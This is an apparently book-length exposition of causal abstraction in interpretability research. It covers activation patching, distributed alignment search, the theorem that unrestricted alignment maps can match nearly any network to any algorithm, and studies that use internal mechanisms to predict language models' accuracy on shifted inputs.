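We test the map with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. We use the input 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 0 as the source. The network answers "no" to both. We then run the base again, but copy U1 and U2 from the source, where both are 0. Then p, q and Y are all 0, and the network answers "yes". The algorithm predicts this answer, because B1 takes its value from the source, where the first pair matches, and B2 keeps its value from the base, where the second pair matches.

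The same result holds for every base and source, because the later layers get information about the first pair only through p. But suppose the input is 0, 0, 1, 1 and we force U1 and U2 to 1. They are equal, so the algorithm predicts "yes". However, p is now 2, Y is 0.02 and the network answers "no". No input makes both units positive, and the definition excludes such states. The algorithm therefore describes the network only in states that some input can produce, which matters to anyone who plans to push activations beyond their usual range.

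### Variables spread across units

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example of what goes wrong. A network has two inputs and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. It has two units:

- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

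The network outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The natural way to match it to the algorithm, with h1 standing for the first input and h2 for the second, fails when we copy h1 from one run of the network into another. We use 0, 1 as the base, where the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and 1, 1 as the source, where they are 0.60 and 1.28. With h1 copied from the source, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "no". The algorithm outputs "yes", because both of its variables are now 1.

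The problem is that each unit mixes both inputs. The point (h1, h2) is the point (x1, x2) rotated by 20 degrees. So we can rotate the base and source points back, copy the first coordinate from the source to the base, and rotate the result forward again. The base's h1 and h2 become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "yes", as predicted.

A change of coordinates like this loses no information because it can be undone. Causal abstraction applies much more widely when we allow such a change before grouping the variables.

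### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right angle for a trained network with hundreds of units per layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. For a single variable, it works like this:

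1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates k to hold the variable.
2. Choose a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Rotate the activations from both inputs, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability.
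5. Repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, step 3 replaces h_b with

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

The matrix R has one column for each of the k coordinates. Rᵀ reads those coordinates from the activations, and R writes the difference back. The search minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer, summed over all the pairs. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The search changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed.

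The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 0.5.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks they had trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects they had never seen. The accuracies for the first layer were as follows:

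| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Best rotation | Best grouping from a search | Grouping closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

No grouping of units that they tried matched the two-comparison algorithm, but a rotation matched it perfectly. When they tried to recover the first object's identity from the coordinates that held the first comparison, they did no better than chance (0.51). The network seems to have kept only the relation between the objects.

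These are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to find the rotation. The search over groupings only tried neighbouring units, and it missed at least one better grouping, so the result doesn't prove that no grouping would work.

As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, which contain no algorithm. It failed on small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take these results as reassurance that the method can't create new behaviour from random structure. The rise in accuracy also shows that a flexible enough search can make a network look somewhat as if it contains an algorithm when it doesn't.

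### High scores for the wrong variable

The same paper contains a warning about perfect scores. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to say whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". If both sentences contain "not", the car sentence implies the taxi sentence instead. A rotation gave an accuracy of 1.00 for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first sentence's distinctive word ("taxi") implies the second's ("car").

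But the coordinates that held this variable could be split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Apparently, they stored only the words "taxi" and "car", not the relation "taxi implies car", which later layers worked out. Copying both words changes the answer in the same way as copying the relation would, so the accuracy would be the same in either case. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the more general objection that the score checks only the algorithm's final output, not its variables, rules or graph. The score is also an average, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the inputs on which an algorithm fits perfectly.

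Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn the number of coordinates and applied it to the chatbot Alpaca. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used it to study how models keep pronouns consistent, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used it to study grammar in different languages.

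*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how to overcome the problem with BERT. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on calendar questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model gets 82% right when the gap is at most a year. Its activations for the months form a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around the circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

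Distributed alignment search located the step where the model combines the month and the gap. Just before one block of units in layer 18, the researchers could replace either the month or the gap with over 95% accuracy. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer "December". Just after that block, accuracy for replacing the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for replacing the answer reached 100%.

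None of this distinguishes the two algorithms, so Feucht and colleagues copied the coordinates that held the answer to a month question into ordinary addition problems. When they copied from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all the month questions, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question produced "February". Even when the model got a month question wrong, this method often showed that it had computed the right sum.

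So the coordinates that scored 100% for "the answer month" held a sum. This is much better evidence than the score alone because the two algorithms predict different results. The researchers also found 28 units in layer 18 that perform most of that layer's computation for addition. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. But the study covers only one model and doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

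### How far to trust the number

Researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample, and often report it without a margin of error. If they fix the number of tests n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true accuracy is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee fails if they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. A version that takes advantage of consistent results needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in most of the comparisons.

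Asiaee's experiments also show how much the accuracy depends on which interventions a researcher tries. They used a network that reads handwritten digits and simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test copied a random selection of the kept units from another image:

| How the network was simplified | Accuracy when copying 10% of units | Accuracy when copying 50% |
|---|---|---|
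| Dropping the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Dropping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A claim of 99% accuracy therefore means little without a description of the interventions. Asiaee also states that a precise estimate doesn't show that the simpler model has the right causal structure.

Other methods also give a guarantee. An earlier paper by Asiaee, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), proves a bound based on how decisive the network is. If the network's top answer leads by more than 2 points and the two models' scores never differ by more than 1, both models must give the same answer. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) chooses its interventions instead of drawing them at random. In one example with coloured digits, seven interventions were enough to certify agreement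 within a set tolerance for changes of limited size.

### Implementing and representing

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of coordinates. Implementation is then a causal relation, because it depends on how the system would respond to interventions and not just on which states it goes through. An early answer required only some mapping under which the system's states followed one another as the computation's do, but with a free choice of mapping, almost any system meets that requirement.

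Whether an algorithm counts as a description of a network depends a lot on which changes of coordinates we allow. Imagine a circuit with two intermediate variables. D1 is whether the first pair of objects matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed from all four objects in one step. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. The circuit never compares the second pair separately, but we can recover that comparison from D1 and D2, which are equal exactly when the second pair matches. If we take D1 and the recovered comparison as our new coordinates, the circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm. But to set the first comparison to "match" in these coordinates, an experimenter would have to rewrite the rule for D2 so that it depended only on the second pair.

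Many people would deny that this circuit makes two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it does implement the algorithm, but that not every true claim of this kind explains much. A difficulty for this view is a 2025 theorem showing that, with no limit on the change of coordinates, almost any network implements any algorithm that gets the same answers.

They also ask when part of a system represents something. Suppose the second pair of objects in the hand-built network is two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. For U3 and U4 to represent whether the faces match, they must meet three conditions:

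- **Information:** their activations must carry information about whether the faces match. They do, because they are equal exactly when the faces match.
- **Use:** the network must use this information to do the task. Interchange interventions can show this, whereas a probe can't.
- **Possible error:** it must be possible for them to indicate a match when the faces differ, or the reverse.

On this view, a causal graph that describes a network can help show that the network represents something in the world. But what the network represents need not be causal, as with the robot vacuum cleaner's floor plan. U3 and U4, for example, represent only a fact about two faces.

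The third condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a trained network treats one particular mismatched pair of faces as a match and gets the answer wrong. If we added an exception for that pair to the algorithm, it would fit the network perfectly. Under this new algorithm, the network's internal state means "a match, or this one pair", so the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents those faces, as seems natural, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

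Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, which leaves out the exception. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally make better predictions. Both reasons are sensible, but neither follows from causal abstraction itself, which favours the algorithm with the exception.

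## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map between a network and an algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible change of coordinates. Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, nearly every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers, so a match would not be evidence of how the network works.

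### Five assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

1. We could list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in every layer.
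5. The network gets the task right for every input.

The second assumption is the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies it, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

The hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects shows what happens when this assumption fails. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four units in its first layer to 0. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for the identity of the first object, and we copy its value from a source input into the base input 0, 0, 0, 0. The answer should stay "yes" if the source is also 0, 0, 0, 0, and change to "no" if the source is 1, 1, 0, 0. But both sources produce the same activations in this layer, so no map can make the network respond differently to them.

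### How the proof works

Suppose there are only four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and we want to "find" a variable V in a layer with two units.

1. Choose new coordinates in which the activations for input 1 become (1, 1), those for input 2 become (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for V, and write a table of V's value for each input.
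3. Take input 1 as the base and input 3 as the source. Copying the first coordinate gives (3, 1). No input produces this point, so we can decide which activations it stands for.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for input 1 if V had its value from input 3. If the answer is "yes", let (3, 1) stand for some activations that make the network say "yes".
5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed points.

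The network now gives the algorithm's answer for all 16 pairs of base and source. But we ran the algorithm ourselves in step 4, and the map stores the results. The network only has to output "yes" or "no" when given suitable activations.

The full proof does this for every layer. There are always enough activations to assign, because if one set of activations clearly produces an answer, infinitely many nearby sets produce the same answer.

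A map like this exists, but it may be very hard to find. With 1,000 inputs, there are already 999,000 mixed points for a single variable.

### Flexible maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues therefore checked whether such maps can be learned from examples. They used distributed alignment search, but replaced its rotation with a small neural network that can also run backwards. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples not used in training.

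The first experiments used small networks trained to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the comparisons was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With the flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so whether the comparisons appear to be stored early in the network depends on the choice of map. (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, from October 2026, makes the related point that agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is.) The most complex map even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

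Next came indirect object identification, the task of working out that Kristi gave the mango to Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tried to match it to four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models:

| Models | Can they do the task? | Match with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all four sizes | No | 100% |
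| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Succeeds, but less accurately |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | Nearly perfect |

The largest of these models started to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start of training. Simpler flexible maps fitted perfectly only later. The fit of rotations improved roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

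The results for untrained models are less paradoxical than they look, because they discredit the accuracy score more than they support the theorem. An algorithm that describes a network must also predict what the network does without intervention, and an algorithm for a task can't do this for an untrained model. Sutter and colleagues themselves say that an algorithm for a task can't be an abstraction of a network that doesn't solve that task. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this failure because it only includes runs with an intervention.

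Another experiment is harder to dismiss, because the networks could do the task and the researchers knew which algorithm each one used. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if pairs 1 and 2 both match or pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm checks these two combinations. The other checks whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. When the maps were rotations, the right algorithm fitted each network perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With flexible maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly.

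### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

One algorithm for the two-pair task has a variable for the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues found no map that worked for this algorithm, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so they looked for the reason they had not found one.

Their explanation is that the flexible map was too small. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them. When they trained it on the full set of 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55% even on its training examples. The information was still in the network, but the network had reduced it to tiny differences. At the input, the closest examples with the same two comparisons were about twice as close together as the closest examples with different comparisons. By the third layer, they were about 45 times as close. A map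 has to magnify these differences enormously to recover the first object.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding and her co-authors Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard overstate this result when they write that the strange maps guaranteed by the theorem "could not even be learned". That is true for this algorithm, but the researchers who obtained the result did learn maps for the other algorithms, including maps that matched untrained networks.

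### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had this argument decades earlier about physical objects. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 popularized the objection that almost anything runs almost any program if we can choose the mapping freely. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A. A rock warming in the sun also goes through three states. If we label the first and third "A" and the second "B", the rock counts as having run the program.

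David Chalmers answered in the 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" A finite-state automaton is a simple machine with a limited number of states. Chalmers replaced its single state with a state that has several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the program requires, including in situations that never come up. The rock fails because we have no reason to think it would have gone through the right states if the program had started differently.

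Causal abstraction includes both of these requirements, since it tests interventions and gives each variable its own coordinates. The theorem gets around them because it lets us choose the coordinates after seeing the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument.

We could prevent the theorem from applying by requiring each variable to have its own physical units, but this would also rule out the rotations that revealed the two-comparison algorithm in trained networks. Any useful restriction has to allow some changes of coordinates and forbid others.

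### A match that explains little

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't look for such a restriction. They are inclined to count even a match through a bizarre map as implementation, because the map gives perfect control. For any change to the algorithm's variables, it specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. The three compare the theorem to the proofs that capable agents must have world models, which leave the form of the model equally open.

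Such a match may still explain little, because we usually see only a sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do next. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by making two comparisons and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A table of past cases can't predict this because it has no entry for arrows. On this view, a good map finds variables that the system would also use on new inputs.

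Experiments on the Pythia models test this idea. The original experiment tested the map on new sentences that reused names from the map's training. When the researchers tested it with new names instead, the flexible map failed on the untrained model but still matched the trained one perfectly, a difference the original test had not shown. A rotation also did fairly well on the trained model.

However, a map can work on new inputs even when the network doesn't use the algorithm. In the task with two pairs, each object is a random list of numbers, so the test objects were new as well, and a flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. In the task with three pairs, the wrong algorithm also fitted new inputs. The map is itself a neural network, and the activations it receives contain everything about the input, so it had probably learned to compare objects and could do the same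 with new ones.

The reply is right about what we want from an explanation, but a high score on new inputs doesn't guarantee that we have it. A better test is whether the algorithm predicts something the map didn't help produce, such as which new questions the network will get wrong when nobody intervenes. Some evidence suggests that variables found with linear maps can help make such predictions.

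### Are linear maps special?

Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. They usually choose rotations, which are easy to learn and to reverse. There are also two good arguments for this restriction.

One argument for linear maps is that each layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a weighted sum can pick out a variable, the next layer can use that variable immediately. Neuroscientists often give a similar reason for using linear maps on brain recordings. The other argument is that a rotation can't do much computing. No weighted sum can check whether two arbitrary objects are the same, so if a rotation finds that comparison, the network has probably done most of the computing itself.

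The experiment with three pairs of objects supports this, since rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks and flexible maps didn't.

But some networks store variables in other ways. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in the sequence in their size. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, and no linear map can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

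*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false positives by combining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map in that test combined a rotation with another linear step. Rotations alone are less likely to produce such results, but they failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the answer.

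Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption about how networks store information, but a researcher who makes it can't use the results as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They are inclined to think that the networks store information linearly, because rotations fit better as training proceeds, but they can't justify the inference formally and recommend deciding case by case.

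Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it, but some of their precautions apply here too. A researcher can check how well a map learns arbitrary labels, or report how accuracy rises as the map becomes more complex. An algorithm has much better support if it fits a trained network with a simple map, and an untrained copy only with a complicated one, than if the only evidence is a single high score.

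### Testing the tests

Another way to improve standards is to test the measures on systems we already understand. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten simulations. (Tiago Pimentel also co-authored the theorem.) One simulates a gas particle by particle, and the correct explanation is a gas law. Another simulates an old microprocessor transistor by transistor, and the correct explanation is its logic gates. For each system the researchers also made incorrect explanations, to see which of more than 30 measures could distinguish them from the correct one.

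Measures that only compare outputs, or only check what information a system contains, were unreliable. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall. However, interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only the final output, detected just two of six faults planted in small test systems.

Méloux and colleagues propose a new measure, the causal abstraction error. As before, L is the detailed system, H is the simpler model, and τ and ω translate between them. The error is

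CAE = average of D(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)))

The average covers a random sample of interventions i, and D measures how different the two results are. Some of the interventions also scramble the parts that the explanation leaves out. For example, suppose someone claims that only U1 and U2 matter in the earlier four-unit network. When both inputs are 0, all the units are 0 and so is the output. If we set U3 to 1, the output changes to 1, so the claim is false.

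This measure caught all six faults, but it missed two without the scrambling. About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems, but rare mistakes take more to find. If an explanation is wrong in one case in a hundred, a researcher needs at least a few hundred interventions to be reasonably sure of noticing.

The theorem still holds. The researchers built the correct maps by hand, so the benchmark tests only whether a measure can judge an explanation when someone supplies a sensible map. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

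*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids choosing an algorithm at all. It asks whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
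3. Do the same for the second network, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat with new variants and take the average, s. The final score, called congruity, is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the networks work differently, each should always be closer to its own variant, so s is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they work the same way, each comparison is a coin toss, so s is about 1 and the congruity is close to 1.

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, who developed the method, tested it on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. For indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia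 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that would take too many resources to analyse.

To make the variants, a researcher must already know which parts of each network matter, and analysts often disagree about that. The method also compares activations linearly, so it could miss a similarity between two networks that store the same variables in different ways. Allowing every possible map, instead of only linear ones, would bring back the original problem, because any two networks that give the same answers would then count as working in the same way.

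## Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs

An algorithm can match a network on every input a researcher has tried and still be the wrong description of it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(()`. A network could therefore classify them all correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The two rules give different answers only for strings like `))((`, which were not in the training data. Some networks followed one rule and some the other. Another 18 used only the first bracket, although that rule would have failed on many of the training strings.

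*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about gender in machine translation. Two accounts of a model fit equally well, and only their predictions about unfamiliar inputs can distinguish them.

New inputs are also a harder test because the researcher can't adjust the account to fit them. With a flexible enough alignment map, the wrong algorithm can match a network almost perfectly, but the researcher has to fix both the algorithm and the map before making a prediction. And since records of past behaviour often leave a system's next choice open, this is where looking inside should help most. (The Bayes nets that predicted a language model's eleventh answer from the other ten only had to deal with a familiar kind of question.)

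### Five tasks, each changed in two ways

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, would get right. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm:

| Task | Variable inside the model | Changes to the input |
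|---|---|---|
| Say who receives an object | Whether the answer is the first or second name | Chinese names; text reworded as a story with a question |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Whether it passes the lower limit, and the upper | Another currency; typos |
| Name a city's country | The country | Another language; worked examples all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | Position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
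| Pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage is from | Whether to refuse | Longer passage; reworded question |

None of the changes affects how the model should solve the task, but they lowered its accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

Each prediction method gives every answer a score, which should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

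### Transplanting a variable into solved cases

The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable that it normally relies on. For the task of working out who gets the mango, it works like this:

1. Take ordinary texts that the model gets right, and use distributed alignment search to find the coordinates that hold the position of the answer.
2. Give the model a new text, in which Li Bai and Du Fu find a mango and Du Fu gives it away. Say it answers "Li Bai", the first name.
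3. Take a solved case in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Juana gives it away. The right answer is "Kristi", the second name.
4. Copy the coordinates from the new text into the solved case and let the model finish. If they hold "first", the answer should change to "Juana".
5. Repeat with other solved cases. The score is the share in which the answer follows, so 15 out of 16 would give 0.94.

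If the answer rarely follows, the model has probably reached "Li Bai" in some other way, and its usual success is no reason to trust it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) supports this idea. It finds that prompts activate a task's attention heads more strongly when the model answers correctly. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) proposes a related measure, the size of the smallest internal intervention that changes the answer.

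Counterfactual simulation should miss a mistake in which the model clearly encodes the wrong position, because the solved cases will follow that position and the score will be high. Huang and colleagues also let researchers work out the expected position from the new text instead of from the model's answer. That would catch the mistake, but anyone who can do it already knows the right answer and could check the model's answer against it.

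Value probing uses the same coordinates without copying anything. Researchers train a linear classifier on the solved cases to distinguish "first" from "second", then apply it to the new text. The score is the higher of the two probabilities, so it is 0.98 if the classifier gives "first" 0.98, but only 0.55 if it gives "first" 0.55 and "second" 0.45. This takes much less compute, since the model doesn't have to run again for each solved case. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a good model.

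### Where the causal methods did better

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with an ordinary probe trained to distinguish right from wrong answers using the activations at the end of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Here are six of the ten, using the most successful version of confidence in each case:

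| Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City question in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Extra multiple-choice option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

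Value probing was less consistent. It scored 0.777 with another currency but only 0.611 with Chinese names.

On familiar inputs, the methods' scores differed much less, and the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. The probe did worse when the inputs changed. On the mango task, its score fell from 0.82 on familiar texts to 0.44, worse than guessing, on reworded ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) suggests that this happens because the activation pattern that goes with right answers changes with the inputs. The activations still contain information about correctness, and a probe trained on the new inputs can find it.

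In the city task, the gap between confidence and counterfactual simulation was wider when the model was less accurate. Each prompt began with two examples from the same country, followed by a question about a city in another country. With Vietnamese examples, the model got 89% right, and both methods scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

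The exam questions were the least favourable case for the causal methods. Huang and colleagues conclude that these methods have no advantage over confidence there, although counterfactual simulation did slightly better with the extra option. They argue this is because questions on algebra and international law share little except the multiple-choice format. The variable they transplanted records only which option the model chose, not how it solved the problem.

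### Does a better match mean better predictions?

Algorithms with higher interchange intervention accuracy should predict a network's behaviour better if that accuracy measures how well they describe the network. On familiar inputs they generally did, but once accuracy was close to 100%, raising it further did not improve prediction. Some variables in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly but were still poor predictors on new inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that when two sets of coordinates have similar accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

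This is encouraging evidence for causal accounts, but only where someone already has one. Researchers had worked out the algorithms in advance, and the inputs changed only in ways that left those algorithms applicable. The method predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what a wrong answer will be or whether the model will do something unexpected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small, and very old by the standards of late 2026. The team tested a 13-billion-parameter model on familiar city questions, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 and confidence scored 0.65, but lacked the computing power to run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

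### A harder test: models that judge code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. The models were mediocre judges, so it would be useful to know when to trust their answers.

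The researchers found six coordinates that controlled the verdict, using programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java), and then predicted which verdicts would be right in another. The average AUC-ROCs were as follows:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
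| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The Qwen results repeat the earlier pattern on a smaller scale. The causal methods lost little when the language changed, and value probing beat the best non-causal method by about 0.04. Six randomly chosen coordinates did far worse than the six found by the search, so the choice of coordinates mattered. But value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation, so the transplants themselves did not improve the predictions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

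Every method did worse when the type of programming problem changed. When the researchers trained on competition puzzles and tested on practical tasks, every trained method for Qwen scored below 0.5. When they swapped the two, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as confidence.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the program itself was correct, but the causal methods had no advantage at this, even for Qwen. Much of every method's success came from recognising hard problems. A probe with access only to the problem, before Qwen had written any code, ranked its programs just as well as a probe with access to the finished program (0.89 in both cases).

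Their results also weaken the link between interchange intervention accuracy and prediction. In some layers of gpt-oss, the coordinates controlled the verdict in 91–95% of interventions, yet predicted its correctness no better than random coordinates did. Coordinates in earlier layers gave better predictions, although they controlled the verdict in only 54–64% of interventions. This is possible because coordinates can control a verdict perfectly even when the verdict is wrong.

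### Prediction without causation

A predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Cheryl's bananas, for example, predict her migraines. Li and colleagues found a similar predictor in the bracket networks. They looked for attention heads that distinguish the places in a string where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones.

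They then tested whether the heads were responsible by making every head attend equally to all the brackets before it. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type. Heads of the second type worked against the rule, so an analyst who relied on prediction alone would have misunderstood what they do. Accepting only causal evidence would still have meant discarding a good predictor of the rule.

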